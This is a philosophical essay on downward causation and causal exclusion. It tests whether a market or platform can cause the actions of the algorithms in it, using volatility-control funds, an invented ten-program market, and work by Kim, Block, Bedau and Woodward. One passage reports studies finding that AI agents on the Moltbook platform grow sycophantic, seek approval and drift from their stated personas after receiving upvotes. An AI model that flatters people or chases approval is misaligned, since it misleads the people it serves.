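# Downward causation and causal exclusion in ecosystems of interacting algorithms

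## What it means for a market or platform to act on the algorithms in it

Downward causation is causation from a whole system to its parts. Philosophers have debated it mostly in relation to minds and brains, and theorists of biology in relation to organisms and populations. The issue also arises wherever many algorithms interact, such as in stock markets full of trading programs, on platforms where software picks the posts people see, and on sites where AI agents (programs that run on a language model and act by themselves) post and reply to one another. People who describe these systems often say that the state of the whole made the individual algorithms do something.

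A typical market claim dates from November 2026, after several weeks of falling share prices. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that heightened volatility is "forcing" volatility-control funds to reduce risk. Volatility measures how widely prices swing. A volatility-control fund follows a rule that puts more of its money into shares when the swings are small and less when they are large. The claim is therefore that the programs sold because the market became volatile.

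The claim about platforms concerns Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had about 185,000 active agents in the data used by *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). According to *The Moltbook Files* (2026), agreeable posts rise in the site's rankings and attract upvotes, and the agents then become more inclined to seek approval. The ranking has the same role here as volatility in the market example.

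To judge either claim, one must decide what the volatility or the ranking contributed. It may have been a distinct cause of what the algorithms did. It may have been a cause only because it is the same thing as everything the algorithms were jointly doing, in which case its name is shorthand for that activity. Or it may have accompanied their behaviour without causing any of it. This matters in practice because an exchange that damps volatility will achieve little if bad news was moving every seller directly.

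### Distinct cause, shorthand or correlate

A few terms make the verdicts easier to state. A component is one algorithm in the ecosystem, such as a trading program, a recommender or an AI agent. *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026) describes a typical one from an analysis by Barclays: a fund with a volatility target of 10% and about 88% of its money in shares. In the simplest version of such a rule, the program divides the target by the market's recent volatility and holds that fraction in shares. If volatility doubles from 12.5% to 25%, the fund goes from 80% in shares to 40%. Barclays estimated that a mildly bearish turn could push these funds below 40% and set off more than $100 billion of selling. (Bank estimates put the assets of all such funds at $300 billion to $500 billion. Hedgeweek's figure for their sales since mid-October is about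 $400 billion, which is hard to credit unless it covers a wider group of sellers.)

A system-level variable is a quantity that describes the ecosystem as a whole, such as market volatility or the popularity of a topic. X's *Trends Recommendations* describes a list of topics popular among people in a particular location, and no single account has that kind of popularity. The component-level pattern is the full list of what every component is doing at a given moment.

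Volatility could also be a distinct cause of the selling, with its own effect on what a fund does next in addition to the effects of the individual trades. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a paper on the safety of groups of AI agents, comes close to this position. It locates the mechanism in local interactions between agents, but holds that macro-level structures "enter as causal inputs". That phrase could mean that these structures are distinct causes, or that they are convenient names for many local interactions. Most claims of this kind have the same ambiguity.

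On the shorthand verdict, "the market was volatile" and a list of who bought and sold what describe the same event. So the volatility does cause the fund to sell, because it consists only of those trades, and the trades cause the fund to sell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes the philosopher Donald Davidson's version of this idea. A desire can be a brain event under another description, just as a building's collapse is still the same event when somebody calls it the event on page 5 of the newspaper.

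This view has a well-known difficulty, which is that events seem to have their effects through some of their properties and not others. A heavy green pear tips a scale because it is heavy, not because it is green. So even if the volatility and the trades are one event, we can still ask whether that event moved the fund by being volatile or by being made of those particular trades. Davidson replied that events cause things simply as events, however people describe them. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers find that reply unsatisfying.

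The system-level state could also be correlated with the components' behavior without causing it, just as a knife's shadow accompanies a cut without making it. Such a correlation can come from a common cause that makes the components act alike without any influence from the system-level state. The November selloff had several possible common causes. Urbahn (2026), in *Ad-hoc*, a note for the German bank Berenberg, repeats the claim that rising volatility forced quantitative investors to cut risk, but also lists news that might have moved sellers directly: fear of regulation after the US midterm elections, the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, and a Federal Reserve governor's call for a large rate rise. Randewich, Valetkevitch and Carew (2026), in *AI tech rout prompts US investors to rush into value stocks*, likewise point to interest rates and doubts about the valuations of AI companies.

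The weight this rival explanation deserves depends on the seller. A human fund manager reads the news, but a volatility-control program may not take it as an input. Newsmax's *Volatility Funds Flip the Script on March Selloff* (2026), a Reuters story about an earlier selloff during a war and an oil price surge, explains that these strategies respond to realized volatility over the past month or more. If that is a program's only input, a war can affect it only through prices. So the volatility claim is much more plausible for these funds than for sellers in general.

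On Moltbook, the common cause is harder to dismiss. *Form Without Function* (2026) attributes the agents' sycophantic tone and uniform vocabulary to the language models they run on, and finds that votes on the site carry little signal. If that is right, the agents would flatter one another with or without a ranking. But *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents post more after receiving many upvotes and that their later posts drift from their stated personas. The shared models can't easily explain a change that follows upvotes, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the upvotes caused it.

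### How the whole depends on the parts

Everyone in this dispute can accept that volatility depends on trading. The usual assumption is supervenience, meaning that the system-level state cannot differ unless the component-level pattern differs. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a Mona Lisa from a dot-matrix printer. The dots determine what the picture looks like, so the picture cannot change unless some dots change. Similarly, if every agent casts the same votes in two runs of a platform, a post must end with the same vote total in both.

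The pattern has to be specified carefully. One-month volatility, for example, supervenes on a month of everybody's trades, including those of people who use no algorithm, rather than on the trades of the present second.

A realizer is a particular component-level pattern that gives the system-level variable its value. Suppose a platform ranks topics by the number of posts. A topic can reach 10,000 posts because 10,000 accounts posted once each, or because 2,000 accounts posted five times each. Those patterns are two realizers of the same popularity. Multiple realization means that many different patterns can give the same system-level value. Philosophers first discussed it in relation to minds. Hunger seems to involve different neural activity in a human and in a shark, so hunger in general can't be identical with either kind.

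"High volatility" is at most shorthand for whichever pattern of trades occurred on a given occasion. It cannot be the name of one pattern, because a quite different pattern may produce the same volatility next month.

A regime, such as "stress" or "calm", is a persistent value or range of values of a system-level variable. Newsmax put the one-month volatility of the S&P 500 at around 21% in early April 2026, more than five points above its 20-year median. An analyst who labels everything above 20% as stress would put that month in the same regime as a month at 60%, so a regime has even more realizers than an exact value.

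Downward causation is causation from a system-level variable to the behaviour of individual components, as when a ranking leads one agent to write a more flattering reply. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1974, writing that lower-level processes "are restrained by and act in conformity to the laws of the higher level" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation*). The psychobiologist Roger Sperry had already argued in 1965 that emergent structures control the molecules they consist of, according to The Information Philosopher's *Downward Causation*.

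Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, notes widespread opposition to downward causation, even in approaches that are not strictly reductionist. Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defends it as legitimate. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson used the term for years to describe how institutions reshape people's habits. In *Downward Causation*, he concedes that none of his examples involved a direct causal relation between one level and another, and he now writes of downward "effects" instead.

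Hodgson also cites an objection by the philosopher Mario Bunge that a whole never acts on its parts, and that parts only act on other parts. The volatility claim is vulnerable to this objection. The funds and related strategies in the Newsmax story manage about $1 trillion, while the S&P 500 is worth roughly $55 trillion, so most of the volatility that any one fund responds to presumably comes from other investors' trades. "The market made the fund sell" might then be a loose way of saying that other investors made it sell, which is ordinary sideways causation between participants.

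### A toy market with ten programs

Real markets are too complex to show clearly where the verdicts differ, so the example below is a market invented for this report.

Ten programs, numbered 1 to 10, each hold or sell at every step. After each step, the exchange publishes how many sold. This count is a published signal, a system-level quantity that somebody computes and sends to the components, which can react to it. "Stress" means that six or more programs sold, and "calm" means that five or fewer did.

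Each program has two options, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns. There are 210 ways to choose six sellers, 120 ways to choose seven, 45 to choose eight, 10 to choose nine and one way for all ten to sell. In total, 386 patterns realize stress and the other 638 realize calm.

What the programs do next depends on the version of the market.

| Version | Rule for the next step | What follows if six programs sold |
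|---|---|---|
| A | Every program sells if the published number is at least six | All ten sell |
| B | The programs sit in a ring, and each sells if both its neighbours sold | Between two and five sell, depending on which six sold before |
| C | Program *i* sells if the published number is at least *i* | Programs 1 to 6 sell |

In version A, only the regime matters. Any of the 386 stress patterns leads to ten sales at every later step, and any calm pattern leads to none.

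Version C also runs on the published number, but "stress" is a poor summary of what moves the programs. Program 3 sells after a calm step with three, four or five sales. Program 8 holds through stress if the number is only six or seven. Program 6 is the only one that sells after every stress pattern and after no calm one. (The number itself never changes: if seven programs sold, programs 1 to 7 sell next, which makes seven again.)

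In version B the exchange still publishes the number, but no program has it as an input. If programs 1 to 6 sold, the exchange publishes a six, and programs 2, 3, 4 and 5 sell next because each had two selling neighbours. If programs 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 sold, the exchange also publishes a six, but only programs 2 and 3 sell next because only they had two selling neighbours.

In version B, each program responds only to two neighbours, but an outsider who saw only the published number and one program's trades might well conclude that stress makes the program sell. Any given program sells after 163 of the 386 stress patterns (42%) and 93 of the 638 calm ones (15%), so if all 1,024 patterns are equally likely, selling is nearly three times as likely after stress. The correlation arises because the program's two neighbours are more likely to have sold when many programs sold.

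Version B also shows why emergence doesn't establish downward causation. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* describes ecosystems of agents whose social dynamics "cannot be predicted from the properties of individual agents alone". The same holds for the ring, since you can't predict the next step's sales from one program's rule without also knowing where each program sits and which ones sold. That doesn't imply that the ring as a whole acts on any of the programs.

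A critic could challenge both the claim that stress is a distinct cause in version A and the claim that it is a mere correlate in version B. In version A, the ten programs' own sales determine the published number, so the critic can attribute everything that happens next to those sales. In version B, the neighbours' sales are part of the pattern that realizes stress, so "stress" might be clumsy shorthand for a real cause.

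### The order of the checks

The first test of a claim that a market or platform acts on its algorithms is Jaegwon Kim's objection in principle. Kim argued that when a lower-level cause is sufficient for an effect, a distinct higher-level cause contributes nothing. If he is right, no market or platform is ever a distinct cause of what its components do. If the objection can be answered, the next step is the intervention test, which involves setting the system-level variable from outside to see whether the components behave differently. The last is the realizer test, which involves swapping one pattern for another with the same system-level value, such as a different six sellers, to see whether the effect stays the same.

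A claim that does badly on those tests may still hold as a claim about constraint. The state of the whole would then limit what components can do but not produce any particular action, much as natural selection limits a population in Campbell's example. Formal measures can then quantify causal strength at the two levels. The next step is to examine evidence from actual markets, platforms and populations of AI agents, where nobody has the full list of patterns and it is easy to make the outsider's mistake about version B. The last step is to choose whether to act on the volatility, the number that the exchange publishes, or the programs' rules.

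## Kim's exclusion argument applied to a market regime

Kim developed the exclusion argument for minds and brains, but other philosophers had used versions of it before him. *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (Raatikainen, 2018) traces its roots to the late 1950s, when Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed that mental states are brain states, because otherwise they would play no part in the causal order. Hilary Putnam's argument from multiple realization (1967) then led many philosophers to give up this identity while still holding that the mind depends on the brain. Norman Malcolm usually gets the credit for the exclusion argument itself, which he used in 1968 to argue that reasons can't cause actions. Kim, who worked on it from the late 1980s, was sure that mental states have physical effects, so he instead concluded that they must be physical states.

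Malcolm and Kim started from much the same premises, but Malcolm concluded that the mental state is not a cause, while Kim concluded that it is identical to the physical state. Anyone who applies the argument to a market must also choose between denying that the regime is a cause and identifying it with the underlying activity of the algorithms.

### Five premises and two stages

The claim to test is that in version A of the toy market, the stress regime made program 1 sell. Say that programs 1 to 6 sold at the first step. The exchange published a six, and all ten programs sold at the second step. Here are Kim's premises, reworded for the market:

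1. *Supervenience.* Two markets with the same pattern of sales are either both in stress or both calm.
2. *Causal closure.* Every sale that has a cause has a sufficient cause at the component level.
3. *Distinctness.* The stress regime is something other than the component-level pattern.
4. *The exclusion principle.* An event with a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause unless it is overdetermined.
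5. *No systematic overdetermination.* It is not the case that every sale after a stress step has two independent sufficient causes.

Overdetermination does happen, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a house that burns down because a lit match falls into the garbage just as lightning strikes. Program 1's sale would be similarly overdetermined if the program also had a rule to sell at closing time and the market closed right after a count of six was published. But stress and the pattern of sales are not independent of each other, as the match and the lightning are, because if programs 1 to 6 sold, then at least six programs sold.

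The first stage of the argument deals with effects on the market as a whole. Suppose stress at the first step caused stress at the second. The second step can't be a stress step unless at least six programs sell in it, so the first step's stress could cause it only by getting at least six programs to sell. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, gives the example of a sculptor, who can make a piece of marble beautiful only by giving it the right shape, colour and texture. Kim infers that higher-level causes have higher-level effects only through downward causation.

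Kim thinks that the earlier stress and the ten sales that the later stress consists of are competing explanations of the later stress. Neil Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, points out that only the earlier stress is a cause, and he sees no reason why a cause should compete with an account of what something consists of. Moore, in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, quotes a broader principle of Kim's that allows an event only one complete source, causal or otherwise. That principle would make the two explanations compete, but it is much less obvious than the fourth premise. The claim about program 1 doesn't depend on it, because a sale by program 1 is already a component-level event.

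The second stage applies directly. Programs 1 to 6 sold, the exchange's software counted six and published the number, and program 1's rule was to sell whenever that number was six or more. Those facts are sufficient for the sale. By the exclusion principle, the sale has no other, distinct cause unless it is overdetermined, and the fifth premise rules out overdetermination as a general account. So either the regime is the same thing as the pattern, or it did not cause the sale.

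Kim usually reaches this point by a different argument, and Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, found a gap in it. Kim reasons that the pattern guarantees the stress and the stress (by hypothesis) guarantees the sale, so the pattern guarantees the sale and counts as its cause. But if a cause is just whatever guarantees something, the pattern also causes the stress, which then causes the sale. Causes in a chain like this don't exclude one another. For example, throwing a brick and the brick's hitting the window both cause the glass to break.

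Because the pattern and the stress are simultaneous, Kim could block the chain by requiring causes to come before their effects. Corry replies that this gives no reason to accept the exclusion principle. A match wouldn't have lit without both the striking and the oxygen, and neither excludes the other as a cause.

In the toy market, we can read off the code that the pattern is sufficient, so we don't have to infer it by way of the regime. That avoids Corry's first complaint but not his second, because we still need a reason to think that a sufficient cause rules out another. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, blames Kim's metaphor of the physical cause doing all the "work". Block says that if there are causal laws at several levels, work can't be added up in this way.

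In his later writings, Kim defended the exclusion principle by treating causation as production. Raatikainen quotes him as saying that causal processes involve phenomena like energy flow and momentum transfer. On that view, the stress regime seems to cause nothing, since no energy travels from the regime to a program beyond what travels through the exchange's network. Philosophers who think that causes are whatever makes a difference to their effects reject this view, and with it the strongest support for the exclusion principle.

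### Closure for software

In the debate about minds, physics supports the closure premise. The encyclopedia cites the conservation laws and the success of neuroscience in finding neural causes of behaviour. Some philosophers use "closure" for the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes, but most avoid that version because it appears to rule out a distinct mental cause from the start. The evidence from physics and neuroscience doesn't show whether a set of trading programs is closed. To establish that, somebody has to find out what inputs each program receives.

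Program 1's code doesn't determine what program 1 does. The same code produces a sale after a published six and a hold after a published five. So "its code made it sell" doesn't name a sufficient cause, and it can't exclude anything. To get a sufficient cause of the sale, you need the code, the exchange's routine for counting and publishing, and the component-level pattern of the previous step. (Strictly, six sales would do. Once programs 1 to 6 have sold, it makes no difference to program 1 what the other four did.)

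The excluding cause is therefore spread across the market, just as the regime is. If stress is excluded as a cause, it is replaced by six programs' sales and the software that connects them to program 1. Kim's argument thus doesn't support the claim that program 1 acted independently of the market.

The stress regime exists as soon as six programs have sold, but the exchange's computer sends the message publishing that number afterwards, before the programs make their next trades. The exclusion principle, in the version that Corry quotes from Kim, covers only causes that occur at the same time, because Kim doesn't object to causal chains. The sales led to the message and the message led to the next sale, so even a strict follower of Kim can accept that the message made program 1 sell.

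Some claims that "the market" moved an algorithm may mean only this. If so, they are ordinary claims about one program sending data to another, and they are false of version B, where no program has the published number as an input.

The toy market is closed because its description leaves nothing out. A real volatility-control fund, however, reacts to prices that human investors also helped to move. If the component level includes only algorithms, closure is false, since a pension manager's sell order can be part of what makes a program sell. The argument then fails at its second premise. One can repair the premise by adding to the component level every trader, human or not, and any news or outside data the traders received. Randomness is a further complication, since an AI agent's language model may pick words partly at random. For such cases, the encyclopedia describes a version of the premise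 on which the lower level fixes the probability of an event but need not fix the event itself.

A defender of the regime could deny closure. Corry notes that emergentists, who believe that wholes have irreducible powers of their own, do deny it, so an argument from closure begs the question against them. *Kim on Emergence* (Shoemaker 2002) develops one such view, in which the parts of a system have "micro-latent" powers besides the ones they ordinarily show. It's hard to see what this would mean for a trading program. Program 1 does have a disposition that appears only when other programs are present, which is to sell when six have sold, but a programmer put it there, so it already belongs to the lower-level explanation. A counterexample would be a program that did something in a crowded market that its code, its inputs and the machine it ran on didn't account for. An engineer who saw that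 would look for a missed input and very probably find one.

### The timing of the regime and the sale

Some claims of downward causation make no sense even apart from the exclusion argument. Kim (1999) discusses Roger Sperry's comparison of the brain to an eddy that carries drops of water along. The eddy is just water moving in a circle, so it seems odd to say that it also makes the water move that way.

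Kim distinguishes two readings of downward causation. On the synchronic reading, the state of the whole at a moment causes a part to be as it is at that same moment. In the toy market, this would mean that stress at the first step made program 1 sell at the first step. But exactly six programs sold at that step, including program 1. If it had held, only five would have sold and the market would have been calm. The stress would already have to exist to cause the sale, but it couldn't exist until the sale had taken place. To explain the problem, Kim appeals to the principle that an object can use a property's causal powers only if it already has that property. He finds the principle plausible but admits that someone could reject it and accept circular causes.

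On the diachronic reading, the state of the whole at one time affects a part at a later time. Stress at the first step made program 1 sell at the second step, and that second sale is not part of what made the first step stressful. Kim sees no circularity here. In his example, a person falls off a ladder and breaks an arm, so something that happens to the whole person changes a part of that person.

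This gives a quick check on claims about real markets. The claim "volatility in November made the funds sell in November" is synchronic as stated, because it covers a single stretch of time and the funds' own sales contributed to the volatility in it. It becomes coherent if you break the month into days, so that a fund's sale on a Tuesday responds to price movements up to Monday's close. A volatility-control rule that uses past price movements already has this form. A loop in which volatility leads to sales and sales lead to more volatility is also coherent if each step follows the one before.

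A claim that passes this check is still open to the exclusion argument, which Kim also applies to diachronic cases. The pattern of sales at the first step comes before program 1's second sale, just as the stress does.

### Sums, patterns and names

Kim accepted that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. In the 1999 paper, he imagines dropping a vase from his office window. As it falls, the vase pushes air molecules aside because of its mass of 1 kilogram, which no part of the vase has.

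His 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*, which Block quotes at length, distinguishes levels from orders, which is meant to make room for such cases. A property's level depends on what sort of thing has it, so a person's properties are at a higher level than a cell's. Orders rank the properties of a single thing. Socrates' goodness, for example, is of a higher order than his honesty, generosity, courage and wisdom, because he is good by having them. Kim says exclusion is a problem between orders. My pain competes as a cause with a neural property that I also have, not with the properties of my individual cells.

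The market has the same structure. "Sold at the first step" is a property of program 3, while "programs 1 to 6 sold and the others held" and "in stress" are both properties of the market. The competing properties therefore both belong to the market, and one is more detailed than the other.

The detailed property is what Kim calls a micro-based property. A thing has a micro-based property when it consists entirely of certain parts that have certain properties and stand in certain relations. Kim says that these properties can have powers that none of the parts have, and the toy market supports this, because no program can make the exchange publish a six by itself. The base also includes the relations between the parts, which weakens a reply to Kim in Symons's *Emergence and Reflexive Downward*. Symons characterizes emergent properties by the effects that structural relations have on the powers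 of the parts. In version B, for instance, the programs' seating order affects what each can do to the others, but a full description of the parts has to include that order.

It is less clear where stress belongs, but the vase example suggests that it is a legitimate aggregate. Mass is a sum, and two vases can each have a mass of 1 kilogram even if their material is distributed quite differently. Stress is the state of having six or more sellers, and the number of sellers is also a sum. If the vase's mass can push air molecules around, it would be arbitrary to deny that the number of sellers can have effects.

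Kim's definition of a micro-based property suggests the opposite, since it specifies particular parts with particular properties. The toy market can be in stress in 386 ways, and by that standard each is a different property. Block presses this objection with the example of jade, which can be nephrite or jadeite, and asks why one aggregate property shouldn't have several compositions. Kim doesn't accept "nephrite or jadeite" as a genuine property. He usually splits the higher-level property into several, one for each composition. This would create 386 kinds of stress, each with its own law about what follows.

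Kim argues for splitting because we can't expect a regularity to carry over from one composition to another. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, they do so because of how human brains are wired, and Martians with different wiring might react differently. This reasoning fits version B, where two different sets of six sellers can lead to different numbers of sales at the next step. "Stress" lumps together conditions that behave differently, so splitting it helps predict what happens next.

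In version A, however, all 386 compositions lead to ten sales, because the exchange publishes the number of sellers and discards their identities. Splitting stress by composition would mean writing the same law 386 times. Block makes this point with rigid bodies. Diamond and glass have different internal structures and break in different ways, but they obey the same law of angular momentum while they stay rigid. Block says Kim has to give a reason to think these differences stop the law from being a real causal law. I can't see what that reason would be for the law about stress in version A.

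Whatever one decides about splitting, the regime keeps its causal status under Kim's argument. He says that a higher-level property regains its causal status if it can be reduced, and he illustrates the three steps of reduction with the gene. You define a gene by its job, which is to pass characteristics from parents to offspring, then discover that DNA does that job, and then explain how. Stress is easy to reduce this way. It is the condition in which six or more programs sell, programs 1 to 6 met that condition on this occasion, and the exchange's code explains how their sales led to a published figure of six. This leaves none of the mystery that makes people doubt that pain can ever be reduced to something physical.

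In a note to the 1999 paper, Kim says that readers may take his argument to be restricted to consciousness and other standard examples of emergent properties, and market stress isn't one of them. He ends the paper with an interpretation on which levels are levels of description. A downward causal claim is then shorthand that describes the cause in higher-level terms and the effect in lower-level terms, and someone else could describe the same cause in lower-level terms.

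So a follower of Kim should accept that the stress regime made program 1 sell, if this means that the sales that amounted to stress made it sell. They should reject the claim that stress contributed anything beyond those sales. The conclusion that the regime is not a cause follows only if you accept the exclusion principle and also hold that the regime is distinct from its realizer on each occasion.

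### Causes that drain away

The exclusion argument also applies to the individual programs in a market, so it can't show that they are the real causes. "Program 3 sold" is itself a higher-level description, because the program could run on different hardware, or on the same server with its data in different memory locations, and the sale would be the same. On any given occasion, the states of some electronic circuits are sufficient for what follows. If a sufficient cause at a lower level excludes a distinct one at a higher level, the circuits exclude the program, the atoms in the circuits exclude the circuits, and so on down.

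In his drainage objection, Block finds it hard to believe that there is no causation above the lowest level of physics, and he adds that physicists haven't settled whether there is a lowest level. If there isn't one, and each level's causal powers drain to the level below, nothing causes anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that his clients shouldn't pay damages because it is an open question in physics whether cancer has ever killed anybody. Since that's absurd, Block concludes that the exclusion principle is wrong.

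Kim's first answer distinguishes levels from orders. He argues that exclusion applies only between properties of the same thing, so causal powers don't drain from Socrates into his cells. Block calls this a Pyrrhic victory because powers could still drain from Socrates's mental properties to his neural ones and then to his atomic ones, even though all of these belong to Socrates.

The second answer is that identity stops the drain. If being water just is being H2O, then water doesn't lose its powers to H2O. Kim thinks micro-based properties are identical with configurations of their parts in the same way. Block replies that multiple composition undermines these identities, as with jade. Campbell lists Paul Noordhof, Carl Gillett and Bradley Rives, and Thomas Bontly as other critics who found Kim's early suggestions for stopping the drain unsuccessful. In *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other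 Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), Kim responded directly to Block and reformulated the argument.

Neither Kim's position nor Block's favours programs over markets. If Kim is right about identity, program 3's sale and the market's stress both keep their causal powers, because on this occasion the sale is identical with some activity in the circuits and the stress is identical with six sales. If Block is right that multiple composition rules out such identities, it rules them out for both programs and regimes, since both have many realizers. A critic who dismisses market regimes as causes but still talks about what the algorithms did needs a reason to treat the two differently, and the exclusion argument doesn't provide one. There may be good reasons of other kinds, such as that an engineer can rewrite a program but can't directly rewrite a regime.

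### Bedau and the glider gun

Mark Bedau argues in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002) that downward causation is harmless as long as the whole is only the combined activity of its parts. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell stays alive if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

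In this world, a glider is a group of five living cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and a glider gun is a larger configuration that keeps producing gliders. Bedau considers a cell in a gun's line of fire, which he calls cell 17. The cell comes alive when a glider arrives, stays alive for three more steps, is dead for the next forty-two, and then comes alive again when another glider arrives. Bedau says that the gun makes cell 17 behave this way and that this is downward causation.

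Bedau thinks this case avoids the standard objections. It isn't circular, because the gun fires before the cell changes. It doesn't break the rules for cells, because the gun works entirely by those rules. And exclusion doesn't arise, because the gun's causal influence is nothing more than the influence of its cells, added up and repeated over many steps, so the two can't compete. He treats this as a special case of a kind of causation that everybody accepts, as when a wave knocks down a sandcastle and thereby moves a particular grain of sand.

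Bedau calls such cases weak emergence if the behaviour of the whole follows from the facts about the parts but nobody could derive it except by simulation. The R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, grows wildly and throws off debris. The only way to tell whether it will grow forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Even an infinitely fast calculator would have to go through the same steps, so the limit doesn't come from human slowness.

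Neither version of the toy market is weakly emergent in this sense. In version A, you can predict everything that follows from the first number. Version B also has a shortcut, which takes a little algebra to find. After *t* steps, a program sells only if a string of *t* + 1 alternate seats, centred on its own position, all sold at the start. With ten seats, that string includes all the odd-numbered seats or all the even-numbered seats by the fourth step. From then on, every program holds unless all the odd-numbered programs or all the even-numbered ones sold at the start. Real markets probably have no such shortcut, but this has no bearing on whether their regimes are causes. Bedau thinks the glider gun is harmless because it consists of its cells, and this reason would be just as good if there were a shortcut for predicting the gun's behaviour.

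On the causal question, then, Bedau is closer to Kim than the term "downward causation" suggests, since both accept the influence of a whole that is nothing over and above its parts. But Bedau moves quickly between saying that the macro cause is identical with the micro causes and saying that they constitute it, and Block's worry about multiple composition concerns the difference between these claims. A particular glider gun may be identical with its particular cells, but being a glider gun isn't identical with any one arrangement of cells, since Bedau shows three guns with different layouts.

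Bedau uses that fact to explain what a description of the whole can add. A messy configuration might happen to produce six evenly spaced gliders without containing a gun. The only explanation would then be the combined history of the individual cells. When a gun produces the same six gliders, the explanation can add that any other gun of that kind would have produced them too. He regards this as an objective feature of the world, not just a convenience for people who can't follow every cell. The stress regime in version A resembles the gun in this respect. A list of the six programs that sold is enough to explain why program 1 sold next, but it doesn't show that any other six would have had the same effect.

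## Testing the claim by setting the system-level variable

Suppose an engineer who doesn't know the programs' rules wants to know whether stress makes program 1 sell. She could put the market into stress, put it back into calm, and compare what program 1 does after each change. Interventionism is a theory of causation built around experiments like this. In Woodward's version, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. An intervention on X changes X from outside and affects Y only through X. The change in Y is regular if, in some range of background conditions, the same setting of X always leads to the same value of Y or the same probabilities for Y. If X is at a higher level than Y, the causation is downward.

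The experiment only has to be possible. It can be true that the funds would sell if someone doubled the volatility of the S&P 500, even though nobody is going to do that.

Many philosophers hoped this definition would defeat Kim's argument, because it doesn't mention energy or any "work" that a cause has to do, but defeating the argument turned out to be harder than it looked.

### Variables that someone can set separately

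In this theory, only variables can be causes or effects, and a variable is something that can take different values. The volatility of the S&P 500 is a variable, and so is the share of its money that a fund keeps in stocks. A market is not a variable, and neither is a program, so "the market made the program sell" can't be tested until someone specifies which quantity changed, and from what value to what value.

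Treating the system-level cause as a variable that can be set helps answer the objection that a whole can't act on its own parts. Woodward (2021), in *Downward Causation Defended*, agrees with critics that most talk of wholes causing their parts is incoherent, but argues that the plausible scientific examples of downward causation don't involve wholes acting on parts. The part-whole relation holds between things, such as a program and a market, while on his theory causal relations hold between variables.

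Woodward reports an example from two critics, the philosophers William Bechtel and Carl Craver. When light hits rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein in the eye, the protein changes shape, which is one stage in the process that turns light into a nerve signal. Bechtel and Craver say the change of shape can't cause the process because it is part of the process. For similar reasons, they deny that a whole mechanism acts on its components. "The selloff made the fund sell" has the same defect if the fund's sale is part of the selloff.

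Woodward replaces vague worries about parts and overlap with a test he calls independent fixability. A set of variables passes if separate interventions could produce every combination of the values each variable can take on its own. It fails if logic, mathematics or the meanings of the words rule out any of those combinations. For example, you can't say hello loudly without saying hello, so neither can cause the other.

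In the toy market, the number of sellers at the first step and program 1's action at that step fail the test, since there can't be ten sellers if program 1 holds. The two-valued regime passes when paired with program 1's action, because the market can be in stress while program 1 holds, and calm while it sells. But there is no causation within the step. If the engineer creates stress by making other programs sell, program 1's action at that step stays the same. If she makes program 1 itself the sixth seller, she changes its action directly, and the stress is a result of that change.

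An intervention that changes two things at once is usually called "fat-handed". Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, uses this idea to explain how a mechanism relates to its components without appealing to causation between levels. The idea fits the sixth seller well, since one override changes both the program and the regime.

The same problem affects Craver's test for whether a part is a working component of a mechanism. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes it, a part passes if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can manipulate a whole and its part independently, as a proper intervention requires. Kistler (2025) discusses the same conflict. So even if a market and a program change together when somebody interferes with either one, that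 doesn't establish that the market acts on the program.

Stress at the first step and program 1's sale at the second step pass the test easily, because the engineer can set each independently of the other. The engineer can force six programs to sell and then disable program 1 before it trades, or keep the market calm and force program 1 to sell.

A careless definition can spoil even a case like that. If an analyst defines stress as "the condition in which volatility-control funds sell", then stress without selling is impossible by definition, and stress can't cause the selling. Woodward similarly argues that a desire for beer can cause drinking because people sometimes want a beer and don't drink it, and sometimes drink one out of politeness. If drinking implied the desire by definition, the desire wouldn't be a cause.

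### The voltage clamp

Woodward's main example of legitimate downward causation is the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse. The model treats a nerve cell's membrane as an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, which creates a voltage across it, and its channels carry sodium and potassium currents. How well the channels conduct depends on the voltage. Since the channels are parts of the membrane, the biologist Denis Noble and others describe the voltage's effect on them as downward causation.

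The currents also change the voltage, which changes the channels again, and this loop produces the impulse. In an undisturbed cell, voltage and currents change together, so it is hard to tell from observation alone which causes which.

Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at whatever level the experimenter chooses, so that it no longer depends on what the channels are doing. They found that the currents and conductances responded as their equations predicted. Researchers can also alter the currents through individual channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady. Experimenters have therefore shown that the voltage and the conductances are independently fixable. Woodward adds that it's hard to understand what calling a conductance a "part" of a voltage could mean.

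The clamp also shows how to make sense of a causal loop. If a diagram has arrows both ways between voltage and conductance, clamping the voltage removes the arrow into the voltage and leaves the arrow out of it. The experimenter can then test each direction separately. Woodward describes the same procedure for monkeys, whose rank in a troop affects their serotonin levels and vice versa. If you move a low-ranking monkey to a troop of smaller animals, his rank and serotonin both rise. If you raise his serotonin with a drug, his rank also rises.

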